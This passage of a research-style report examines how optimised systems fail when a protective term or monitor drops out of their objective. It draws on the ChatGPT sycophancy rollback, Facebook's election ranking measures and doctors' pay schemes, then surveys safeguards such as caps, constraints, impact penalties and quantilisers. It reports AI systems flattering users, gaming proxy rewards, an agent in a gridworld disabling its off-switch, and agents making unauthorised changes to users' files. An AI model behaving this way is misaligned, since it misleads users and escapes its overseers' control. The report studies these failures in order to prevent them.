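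OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and most of the results looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, didn't track sycophancy. Its A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users, relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were the same kind of data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to earn them should do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

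The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI offered it as an early assessment a week after the release. It published no ablation (training runs that each leave out one change) and no figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after the update. The rollback doesn't identify the cause either, because it reversed all the changes at once.

The thumbs data may have done most of the harm directly, rather than by diluting the primary signal. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift. An ablation could test this explanation by replacing the thumbs ratings with a reward of the same size that doesn't favour agreement. If flattery still increased, dilution would be the better explanation. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

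OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it decides on releases. It began adding sycophancy tests to that process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. These steps make it more likely that someone will notice when a protective term has been outweighed. None of them restricts the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, so the same imbalance could arise again in training.

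### Facebook's emergency ranking measures

Around the US election of November 2020, Facebook made 63 temporary changes to the ranking of its news feed, which staff called "break-glass" measures. They were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the vote. The company later withdrew them. This case is closer to a lost term than the ChatGPT case is, because the protection ended while the system kept running.

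*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect from Meta's records of how often people viewed links to news articles. The analysis included links shared at least 100 times, from more than a thousand outlets. An outlet counted as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting as mixed or worse. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower in relative terms, so a share of 10% would become 7.6%. NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results.

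The researchers give no separate figure for the period after the measures ended. If the share returned to its old level, it rose about 32% from its low point.

The estimate is limited because it compares one period with another, without a group of users whose ranking stayed the same. Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged in those months, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the estimated 24%. But people may also have turned to established news outlets to follow the count and its aftermath, which would have lowered the untrustworthy share even without Facebook's measures. The exact timing or effect of most of the 63 changes isn't public, so nobody outside the company can match them to movements in the data.

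At the time, Guess and colleagues were running a randomised experiment, reported in *Science* in 2023, that gave some users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary, algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues replied in a letter to the journal, which Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, dates to 26 September 2024. They argued that the emergency measures, which the 2023 paper didn't report, could explain a considerable part of that gap. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal's editors accepted in an editorial that the measures may have influenced the paper's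 conclusions.

Data from that experiment could help settle the question. Changes to the ranking should have had little effect on people with a chronological feed, so those people could serve as the missing control group. If the measures worked, the gap between the two feeds should have widened after 3 November. But the experiment ended before the measures did, so its data can't be used to measure the effect of withdrawing them.

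Facebook's reasons for withdrawing the measures are also disputed. Bagchi and colleagues cite some employees' claims, in internal documents and interviews, that the company did so for the sake of growth. If those employees are right, the system lost the term because Facebook's owners changed what they wanted from the feed, not by accident. The measures were also temporary from the start.

More exposure to untrustworthy news doesn't necessarily change what people believe. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment during the same election that cut users' exposure to such sources by about 70% and had no measurable effect on their attitudes. The average user already saw little of this content, and a small group saw most of it. A 24% change therefore probably did little to the average user's opinions. But the experiment altered only the feeds of people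 who had agreed to take part, so it couldn't measure how changing everyone's feed would affect what publishers post.

### Paying doctors by results

In 2004 the UK began paying general practices (family doctors' surgeries) partly according to quality indicators. The Quality and Outcomes Framework initially covered more than 150 indicators and supplied 20–25% of practices' income. Each indicator carried points, and each point was worth money (£126.77 by 2010). A practice's payment under the scheme was therefore a weighted sum, and dropping an indicator set one of the weights to zero while doctors went on seeing the same patients.

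The scheme dropped 40 of its 121 indicators in 2014. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compares 12 indicators that lost their payment with six that kept it, using records from 2,819 English practices. Recorded care fell on all 12 in the first year and changed little on the other six.

Scotland went further and abolished the whole scheme in April 2016, mainly to reduce paperwork, but kept collecting data for three years. England continued to pay. Morales, Minchin and colleagues compared the two countries on 16 indicators in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (2023). Relative to England, recorded care in Scotland fell significantly on 12 of them after one year and on 10 after three.

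The size of the fall depended heavily on how information gets into a patient's record. The table shows first-year changes in percentage points.

| Measure | Country | How it enters the record | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for high blood pressure | England | Staff enter it | −62.3 |
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Scotland | Staff tick a box | −31.0 |
| Foot screening in diabetes | Scotland | Staff tick a box | −13.8 |
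| Control of high blood pressure | Scotland | Staff enter a reading | −10.5 |
| Thyroid test for an underactive thyroid | England | Automatic | −12.1 |
| Cholesterol control in heart disease | England | Automatic | −10.7 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes (loosest target) | Scotland | Automatic | −3.2 |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Scotland | Mostly automatic | −0.8 (not significant) |

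The largest falls were in things that staff had to record. A doctor can still give lifestyle advice without recording it. If a blood pressure reading goes into a free-text note, the scheme's software doesn't count it, and the scheme treats the missing reading as a failure to control the patient's blood pressure. Recorded control could therefore fall by ten points without any change in patients' health. Staff could also tick the box for a care plan without evidence that the plan was any good, so it is unclear how much care the high scores had represented.

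The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, made a similar objection to the Scottish study. Pulse, a publication for family doctors, reported that the association urged "considerable caution" because the study couldn't separate the care patients received from how that care was recorded.

Changes in recording can't easily explain the fall in thyroid tests, because laboratory results enter the record automatically. Minchin and colleagues conclude that the care itself changed too. Morales and colleagues found much smaller falls in automatically recorded measures, and think the effect on care in Scotland was probably negative but small. Together, the studies suggest that care got worse when payment stopped, but by far less than the largest recorded falls.

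When the payment for a task ends, a practice has less reason to do the task and less reason to report it. The same problem could affect an AI system if a protective term rewards the people who supply its readings. Losing the term would then also weaken monitoring of what it protected.

Most of the damage to the Scottish records appeared quickly. The gap in mental health care plans reached 31 points after one year and 40 after three. The decline need not be gradual, since a practice can stop filling in a form on the day the payment ends. But the study had only one data point a year, so it couldn't detect a slow start lasting only a few months.

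### When the payment comes back

The strongest evidence that payment caused these changes comes from a check that lost its payment and later regained it. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) studied English patients with serious mental illness, who are supposed to have several physical checks every year. In 2014, practices stopped receiving money for checks of body mass index (BMI) and cholesterol, but were still paid for blood pressure checks. The study used blood pressure checks on the same patients as the control, so differences between patients or practices can't explain the results.

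Relative to blood pressure checks, BMI checks fell by 14.3 points within two years and cholesterol checks fell by 6.8. When the BMI payment returned in 2019, BMI checks rose by 10.2 points in a year. The payment for alcohol checks ended at the same time, and those checks fell by 11.9 points. An outside event could explain both changes only if it pushed BMI and alcohol checks in opposite directions in the same year, just as their payments changed.

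The unadjusted share of patients who had a BMI check fell from 66% to 48% in the two years after the payment ended, then rose to 57% in the first year after it returned. The data end there, so it isn't clear whether the share later recovered fully.

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results for 31 indicators that lost their payment, including those from the English and Scottish studies. Compared with earlier trends, the median indicator was 10.7 points lower one year after payment ended and 12.8 points lower after three years. Introducing payments had produced smaller median gains of 6.1 points after one year and 0.7 after three.

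For the 14 groups of indicators where the review had data on both changes, the median gain three years after payment began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9 points. These practices may therefore have ended up doing worse than if the payments had never existed. Ho and colleagues suggest that payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation. But the comparison is uneven because care was already improving when the payments began, and the gains count only improvement beyond that trend. If the trend would have slowed without the payments, they did more good than the figures show.

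### The same experiment in California

Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care provider, paid its facilities for meeting targets and sometimes changed which targets it paid for. *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators* (Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues, 2010) covers 35 facilities in northern California with about 2.5 million adult patients. The screening rate for diabetic eye disease rose from 84.9% to 88.1% over five years with payment, then fell to 80.5% over four years without it. The cervical screening rate fell from 78.0% to 74.3% over five years without payment and began to rise when payment returned.

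The researchers estimate the effect at about 3.1 points a year for eye screening and 1.6 for cervical screening. These figures are larger than the raw falls, probably because their model compares the unpaid years with the paid years, when screening rose slightly.

No group of facilities kept the payments for comparison. Kaiser also stopped sending facilities reminder lists for eye screening when it withdrew the money, so losing the lists may account for some of that decline. For cervical screening, it kept the prompts and continued to report results to facilities, so the smaller decline there is a better estimate of the effect of removing the money alone.

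These declines look more gradual than the British ones, partly because of how Kaiser counted. Patients counted as screened if they had had an eye appointment in the previous two years or a cervical smear in the previous three. Somebody who had a smear in the last paid year would still count as screened for two more years, even if the facility had stopped inviting patients. Measuring a side term this way delays the warning its decline could give.

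### Studies that found no decline

Some studies found that care held steady when payments ended. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) examined eight indicators that the UK scheme dropped in 2006 and 2011. The scheme's central database didn't track indicators after their removal, so the researchers reconstructed them from the records of 644 practices. Of the six indicators that lost their payment in 2011, five showed no significant change, and the sixth fell by only 1.2 points.

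Most of these tasks still earned practices money indirectly. Practices were no longer paid for measuring a diabetic patient's blood pressure, but they were still paid for controlling it, and a patient without a reading counted as uncontrolled. The remaining term therefore still rewarded the measuring that the dropped term had protected, so a practice that cared only about payment would have kept doing it.

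Flu vaccination for people with asthma is harder to explain in this way. The vaccination rate stayed between 78% and 79% for six years after the payment ended, even though new evidence had cast doubt on whether the vaccine helped these patients. Practices had other financial incentives to vaccinate some of them, such as those over 65, but those incentives did not cover about two thirds of patients with asthma. Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest that staff routines and patients' expectations may keep such work going.

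Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues (2021) studied measures that the US government had dropped from its public ratings of private Medicare insurance plans, in *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?* The dropped measures also stopped affecting bonuses. Morales and colleagues list this among the studies that found no decline, and suggest that other parts of a wider improvement programme may have sustained performance.

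### Did the effort go elsewhere?

Theory predicts that a practice with a fixed amount of time will move effort from tasks that are no longer paid for to those that still are. The British studies show little sign of this. In England, the six indicators that kept their payment barely changed. Matias and colleagues' figures imply that blood pressure checks, which practices could have done more of, fell by about two points in the year after the other payments ended. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* describes 29 practices in Tower Hamlets, London, that left the scheme. Their scores fell even on five indicators that still carried an incentive.

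Other evidence fits the theory better. Kaiser moved the money from each dropped target to others, so the total stayed roughly the same. Control of high blood pressure, which kept its payment, rose from 58.3% in 2002 to 78.2% in 2007, while screening declined. There was no comparison group, so blood pressure control might have risen anyway.

Scotland removed every payment in its scheme, so no paid task remained to draw effort away from the others. *An interrupted time-series analysis of the effects of withdrawal of financial incentives* found no substantial change in how Scottish practices recorded one heart condition, and suggests that ending a whole scheme may weaken the effect on any single task. The smaller falls in Scotland's automatic measures fit this idea, but the support is weak because England's figures come from different tests.

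Doctors could also have moved their effort to work that no indicator measures. Scotland abolished the scheme partly to give doctors more time for patients, and Morales and colleagues had no data on care outside the indicators. If doctors used the time to listen to patients longer, the indicators would show only what got worse. CPRD, a UK database of patient records, lists a planned study of where effort went after 2014, because earlier research had examined only the patients and tasks that lost their payments.

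### Which case is closest to a lost term?

The withdrawal of doctors' payments is the closest match to removing a term from an objective. A known term was removed from the payment formula on a known date, the same practices kept operating, and researchers still had data afterwards. England and the blood pressure checks also provided control groups that kept their payments. Facebook's withdrawal has the same basic structure, but it involved dozens of changes whose timing is mostly unknown, and nobody designed measurements around their removal. The ChatGPT update is the only case of an AI model trained on a sum of rewards, but it is the furthest from a removal because a new term was added and the old one stayed.

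The medical evidence is limited because doctors don't optimise their payments the way a training algorithm optimises a reward. A practice that cared only about payment would have let BMI checks fall to their minimum, but they settled at 48% and stayed there for about four years. In Scotland, 90% of heart patients were still taking drugs to prevent clots three years after the scheme ended. Payment was only one of doctors' reasons for doing these tasks, alongside professional norms, habits and patients' expectations, so removing it lowered the weight they gave a task without bringing it to zero.

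A trained AI system also keeps habits from before the term disappeared, but further training on the remaining reward can directly overwrite them. A doctor's norms don't depend on the payment formula, so the fact that BMI checks stayed stable is little reason to expect stable behavior from a model that is still training.

Doctors also know when a payment ends and can ask why. Kaiser told its staff about each change. Some may have concluded that eye screening mattered less than before, while others may have disagreed and kept it up. A recommender gets no comparable information when its survey feed breaks unless its designers provide it.

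Payment can also change people's motives. *Multitasking two part contracts and bunching* (2025) lists the crowding out of inner motivation as a limit on incentives, separate from the problem of dividing effort between tasks. If this happened in British surgeries, some of the decline came from doctors who came to care less about a task while they were paid for it. The simple model of P + λS has no such effect, because adding a term and then removing it leaves the rest of the objective unchanged.

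## How can an objective be built so that losing a term does less harm?

Family doctors kept up much of their work after the payments for it ended, because they had other reasons to do it. An optimiser responds only to its objective, so anything that limits the damage from losing a side term must be in place before the run. Designers can change the proxy, the side terms, the rule that combines them or the way the optimiser searches. Researchers have tested most of these choices on rewards that were incomplete or inaccurate from the start, but not on systems that lost a term partway through.

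### A ceiling on the proxy

One simple precaution is to stop rewarding the proxy beyond some level. In the earlier example with P = x and S = −x²/2, the balance is at x = 1. Suppose the designers cap P at 1.5. Nothing changes while S works, because the balance lies below the cap. If S disappears, the optimiser raises x to 1.5 and gains nothing by going further. True value falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and stays there however long the run continues.

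Diminishing returns alone don't have this effect. If P is the natural logarithm of x, the balance is still at x = 1. Once S is gone, x grows more slowly, reaching 3 in the time it would take to reach 5 with P = x. But x never stops growing, and a program that jumps straight to the best point isn't delayed.

A proxy with an upper limit can still fail if the optimiser can only approach that limit. In the earlier example of unlimited damage, the proxy could never exceed 1, yet the optimiser reduced true value by 128 points to gain the last 0.04 on the proxy. The proxy therefore has to stop rising at a level the system can reach.

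Noise weakens the ceiling too. Suppose the reading of x is half a point too high half the time and half a point too low the rest. At x = 1.5, the low readings fall short of the ceiling, so the optimiser keeps going until x = 2, where true value is zero. This is a mild form of the problem with the widget-making AI, which had a modest target but kept working to hit it more reliably.

The designers also need a rough idea of where the balance is. A ceiling of 3 would let true value fall to −1.5. A ceiling of 0.8 would lower true value by 0.02 all the time, but losing S would then do no further harm. That looks worthwhile when the side term protects something important and its monitor is unreliable.

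Limiting the size of the reward, or clipping it, has helped only a little in language-model training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to stop a model from exploiting errors in a proxy reward model, using a second reward as the true one. Clipping raised the true reward from 3.52 to 3.72, while a penalty aimed at the features the model was exploiting raised it to 4.38. Clipping probably did so little because it doesn't change the ranking of answers below the limit, so the model can still earn more reward by using a trick that lifts an ordinary answer's score. But the targeted penalty relied on labelled examples of the bad behaviour, an advantage that a team facing a new problem wouldn't have.

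### Several terms that protect the same thing

Designers can also spread the protection over several side terms, each with its own monitor. If they split S into two halves of −x²/4, the balance stays at x = 1. If one half then fails, the optimiser maximises x − x²/4, so x rises to 2 and true value falls to zero, but no further. If they split S into four quarters instead, losing one raises x only to 1.33 and leaves true value at 0.44, while losing three raises x to 4 and lowers true value to −4.

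A more cautious design makes each term strong enough to provide all the protection by itself. Two full copies of S hold x at 0.5, where true value is 0.375. If one fails, x rises to 1 and true value rises to 0.5. The first failure therefore does no harm, but the design gives up 0.125 of true value for as long as both copies work.

The UK's payment scheme for doctors had overlapping terms by accident. When the payment for measuring diabetic patients' blood pressure ended, the payment for controlling it still rewarded the readings, and practices kept taking them. This is probably the best evidence that overlapping terms work, because a term was actually removed, although doctors also had other reasons to take the readings.

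Overlapping terms help only if they fail separately. If each of two terms has a 1% chance of failing during a run and the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If both terms come from the same survey form, an update that breaks the form removes both, and the chance of losing both is back to 1%.

Shared training data causes a less obvious version of the same problem. A platform might train two models to predict survey answers, so that one can stand in for the other. If both learned from the same old answers, they will tend to overrate the same videos, and neither will keep an optimiser from choosing them.

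Splitting a term also doesn't stop the proxy from outweighing it. If each minute of watching starts to count double, the two halves of S together are exactly as weak as the undivided S would be.

### How the terms are combined

When an objective adds its terms together, a gain in one term can make up for any loss in another, but designers can choose a different rule. In the first example, the weighted survey contributes 2 points for the 12-minute video and 8 points for the 8-minute video.

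The table shows which video ranks first under four rules. Each pair of scores lists the 12-minute video's score before the other video's. "Strict priority" compares survey scores first and uses watch time only to break ties. In the last column, the program fills in an old average survey answer of 3, which counts as 6 points.

| Rule | Survey working | Missing survey skipped | Missing survey read as 0 | Old average filled in |
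|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8-minute (14, 16) | 12-minute (12, 8) | 12-minute (12, 8) | 12-minute (18, 14) |
| Minimum | 8-minute (2, 8) | 12-minute (12, 8) | Tie (0, 0) | Tie (6, 6) |
| Product | 8-minute (24, 64) | 12-minute (12, 8) | Tie (0, 0) | 12-minute (72, 48) |
| Strict priority for the survey | 8-minute | 12-minute | 12-minute | 12-minute |

All four rules choose the same video while the survey works, so ordinary tests would not distinguish them. If the program skips the missing survey, every rule chooses by watch time alone. If it reads the survey as zero, the minimum and the product give every video a score of zero, and raising watch time no longer improves the score. Until somebody repairs the survey, the ranking is arbitrary, which is bad for the platform but easy to notice.

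If the missing survey score is filled in with its old average of 6, the minimum caps every video's score at 6, so watch time beyond 6 minutes adds nothing to the score. The product gives no such protection, because multiplying every video's watch time by 6 leaves the order unchanged. Giving the survey strict priority fails in all three cases, even though it sounds like the strongest protection, because watch time decides the ranking once every video ties on the survey.

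Zero also means different things for different terms. A survey score of 0 is worse than any real answer, but 0 is the best possible value for a penalty such as −x²/2. A program that enters 0 for a missing penalty therefore records perfect behaviour. To get the protective effect, the designers have to enter the worst value on the scale instead.

The safer rules have drawbacks in normal use. Under the minimum, a video with 2 survey points scores 2 whether people watch it for 2 minutes or 60, so one noisy survey answer can decide its rank. Survey answers are often missing on real platforms such as Kuaishou, so a minimum that treated each missing answer as zero would give almost every video the same score. If the program skips missing answers instead, the 12-minute video scores 2 with its survey answer and 12 without it, so its creator would gain by discouraging people from answering.

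A softened minimum avoids some of this. With two terms a and b, the score

−ln(e^(−a) + e^(−b))

is close to the smaller of the two, but it still gives some credit for improving the larger one. That credit brings back a weakness of some bounded proxies. With 6 filled in for the survey, the score creeps towards 6 as watch time rises and never reaches it, so the optimiser always has a slight reason to push further.

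### Constraints in place of penalties

Instead of choosing a weight, designers can set a limit and let the training procedure find the weight. The task becomes to maximise P while keeping S at or above some threshold θ. A common method gives the side term an adjustable weight, μ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The system optimises P + μS, and after each step the program updates the weight:

μ ← μ + η(θ − S), but never below zero

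Here η is a small step size. The weight rises when S is below its threshold and falls when S is comfortably above it. Beigi and colleagues compare this multiplier to a thermostat.

In the x example, let the limit be S ≥ −0.5, which holds x to 1 or less. Suppose μ starts at 0.5 and η is 0.1. The best x for that weight is 2, which puts S 1.5 below its limit, so μ rises to 0.65. The best x is then 1.54, and μ rises to 0.72. The process settles at μ = 1 and x = 1, the same balance as before, without anyone choosing the weight.

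A constraint keeps a side term from being outweighed. If the reward for watch time doubles, a fixed weight of 1 lets x rise to 2, where the original true value is zero. With a constraint, μ rises to 2 and brings x back to 1. If the primary reward in the ChatGPT case had worked this way and had really measured flattery, its weight should have increased when the thumbs-up reward was added.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model, as it learned to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They judged quality by an average of other automatic measures, not by human ratings.

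When a model was trained on either of two rewards alone, its quality rose and then fell. The proxy point is the reward level at which quality started to fall. Training then used the two proxy points as thresholds and made closeness to the starting model the main goal, so the model changed only as much as needed to reach both thresholds.

Two versions of this method beat ordinary training on a fixed weighted sum. The first kept each reward at or above its threshold. The second held each reward exactly at its threshold by letting the weight go negative, so that training pushed a reward back down when it had risen too far. The second version did slightly better by the end, and it remained more stable when the researchers trained for three times as long. A third version, which maximised the rewards but did not let them exceed their thresholds, was unstable and did less well.

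Moving the thresholds even 10% up or down made the results worse. So did estimating each threshold separately, because the two rewards were correlated. Finding the thresholds took either ten training runs or one longer run with a built-in search, and both methods required repeated checks against the true measure of quality. A team that has just lost a side term may no longer have such a measure.

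When a term is lost, the choice of main goal may matter more than the thresholds. In ordinary training, losing a side term leaves the optimiser pursuing the proxy. In the best versions of Moskovitz and colleagues' method, the main goal is to stay close to the starting model. If both rewards dropped out, the optimiser would pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, which is much safer than raising a proxy without limit. They didn't test this, and it would work only if the starting model was acceptable.

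A constraint protects no better than a penalty when the measurement it relies on fails. If the reading of S freezes, it no longer responds to x, so the penalty stops holding x back, whatever its weight. The failure is slower if S still reaches the objective and only the copy used to adjust the weight freezes. If that copy sticks at −0.4, slightly better than the limit, and η = 0.1, the weight μ falls by 0.01 per step. After 50 steps x has reached 2, and after 90 steps it has reached 10, where the true value of S is −40.

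If the copy had stuck at −0.6 instead, μ would have kept rising indefinitely and pushed x towards zero, leaving the system harmless but nearly useless. A constrained system usually rests at its limit, and noisy readings fall on either side of it, so the last reading before the failure may determine which outcome follows.

When the measurements work, constraints and penalties can perform about equally well. Beigi and colleagues got a true reward of 4.35 with a constraint on the exploited features and 4.38 with a fixed penalty. In a separate test on overcautious models, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8% with the constraint and to 8.2% with the penalty. The advantage of the constraint was that nobody had to tune the penalty's strength.

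### Limiting impact in general

All of these designs protect things that somebody thought to name. Another approach is to discourage the system from changing anything it doesn't need to change, in the hope that this also protects whatever the objective leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start with the ideal case, in which the system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level. In their Proposition 2, the proxy is the true value calculated with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels. The proxy and the true value are therefore equal in every state the system may enter, so raising the proxy raises the true value by the same amount.

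In the recommender example, losing diversity and wellbeing from the objective lowered true value from 20 to 14.1. If the system must instead hold those two at 5 each, they use 50 of the 100 units of attention. The best it can do with the other 50 is to keep revenue and engagement quality at 5 each, so true value stays at 20. The system can also still improve. If revenue had been 1 and engagement quality 7 when the terms were lost, it could move both to 5 and raise true value from 18 to 20.

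Holding wellbeing constant requires knowing what it is, and a broken monitor no longer provides that information. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the set of omitted attributes is presumably large and unknown. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties on change that don't require a list of these attributes.

#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for closing off possibilities. Let R(a, b) measure how easily the agent can get from state a to state b. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if b is out of reach. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

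R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), counting only decreases

where the baseline is a state that the agent is compared with. If breaking a vase puts half of all states permanently out of reach, and the agent could otherwise have reached them at once, the penalty is 0.5.

One test used a small grid in which a box blocked the way to a goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushed it aside. An agent with no penalty took the shortest route, while one with the reachability penalty took the longer route almost every time. A cruder penalty, which measured only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, failed because both routes made that impossible and so received the maximum penalty.

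The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by other people. In a grid with a sushi bar, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another grid, it earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have without the rescue.

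Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing isn't always safe. In their example, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so an agent driving the car isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too.

The exact measure needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. The researchers also tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of true performance. Someone designing a penalty against unforeseen losses wouldn't have that measure.

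#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, Q is the most reward that the agent could expect to collect from then on. The penalty for an action is

λ × (sum of |Q after the action − Q after doing nothing|) / (sum of Q after doing nothing)

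Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a box into a corner changes these values to 4, 8 and 5, while pushing it aside changes them to 9, 8 and 6. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.20 for the first push and 0.03 for the second. The agent therefore chooses the second unless the detour reduces its reward by more than the difference between the penalties, even though none of the auxiliary goals refers to boxes.

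An ordinary agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of five small grids, while an agent with this penalty avoided it in all five. In one grid, the agent could disable an off-switch to avoid being shut down before it reached its goal. Disabling the switch would have greatly increased its ability to pursue almost any goal, and the penalty applies to increases as well as decreases, so the agent with the penalty left the switch alone. A variant without a model of the environment failed this test because it looked only one step ahead.

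The standard version used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. These rewards overlap much more than the two halves of S, which suggests that losing most of them would do little harm. However, they all share one estimate of what happens if the agent does nothing, so an error in that estimate would affect all of them.

Designers can also set the penalty's weight, λ, wrongly. The agent never finished its task when λ was above 1, and side effects returned when λ was too small. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, so that the agent's early mistakes come from too much caution.

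The penalty counts improvements as changes, so an agent that has damaged something would also be penalized for repairing it. The method covers wellbeing only if the system's description of the world includes something that changes with wellbeing. A recommender whose only data about its viewers is their clicks could make them miserable without much change in its ability to earn any reward based on clicks.

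#### Tests on language models

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the idea to language models and combined it with an adjustable weight. They replaced Q with scores from five overseers, each a small model that judged one ethical question, such as honesty or harm. An action's penalty was the total difference between its scores and those of the most cautious action available. After each step, the weight λ changed by η × (violation − α), where α was the violation rate the designers would accept.

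They tested this on a text adventure game in which a stronger model chose the actions. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Steps with avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

Halving the violations cost about five points of reward, which is within the variation between runs. The strictest target was much more expensive.

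The results assume that a monitor keeps reporting violations. If the reports stopped and the program counted that as no violations, then with a target of 10% and η = 0.1 the weight would fall by 0.01 per step. The highest weight in those runs averaged 0.57, and a weight that high would reach zero after about 57 steps. The general form of the update has no floor at zero, so if the reports stayed missing for longer, the penalty would become a bonus for departing from the cautious action. Overman and Bayati prove that their guarantee still holds when reports are late, as long as the delay has a limit, but the proof doesn't cover reports that never arrive.

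The five overseers were also the same model with different instructions. A fault in that model could disable all of them together.

Agents that do office work need something of this kind. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 frontier models were given 201 office tasks and made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved their goal, so checking only for success would have missed most of the problem.

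For these agents, developers mostly rely on simpler measures related to the impact penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that run outside the model, including one that limits each action to the permissions it needs and one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A guard like this could still stop an agent from deleting emails after compaction had removed the user's rule about approval, because it doesn't depend on the text the model reads. However, it requires accurate information about what each tool does. Tools often carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but a census of 98,291 tools found the labels too coarse to be reliable.

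### Choosing good actions instead of the best one

A quantiliser weakens the system's search for high-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designers start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would do in the same position. The system ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth.

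Quantilising limits harm that nobody has written into the objective. A quantiliser keeps a fraction q of the trusted distribution and scales up the probabilities to sum to 1, so any action is at most 1/q times as likely as before. If people would take a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000. More generally, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound does not depend on S, so it still holds if S is dropped from the objective.

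In the example with x, if people choose settings spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average true value is 0.33. If S is missing, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks settings between 1.8 and 2, whose average true value is 0.09. A full optimiser would keep raising x without limit. The quantiliser prevents disaster here, but it does worse than copying people.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) found a similar pattern in three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy was how far it leaned, and the optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers achieved more of the true goal than the optimisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

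Carey also showed that the guarantee holds only if the missing term has an upper limit, as a survey with a top score does. Without a limit, people's actions might look acceptable on average because a few superb ones offset some terrible ones, and the quantiliser might pick only the terrible ones.

The bound on harm weakens as the system becomes more useful. To achieve something that people manage once in a million attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound is then a million times the human level. Ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI notes. If a disaster requires ten unlikely choices in a row and the system quantilises each one separately with q = 0.1, the disaster can be up to ten billion times as likely.

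Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. For a language model, the natural candidate is the model before further training. A common method called best-of-n draws n answers from this model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Any given answer is then at most n times as likely as before, so best-of-n has much the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

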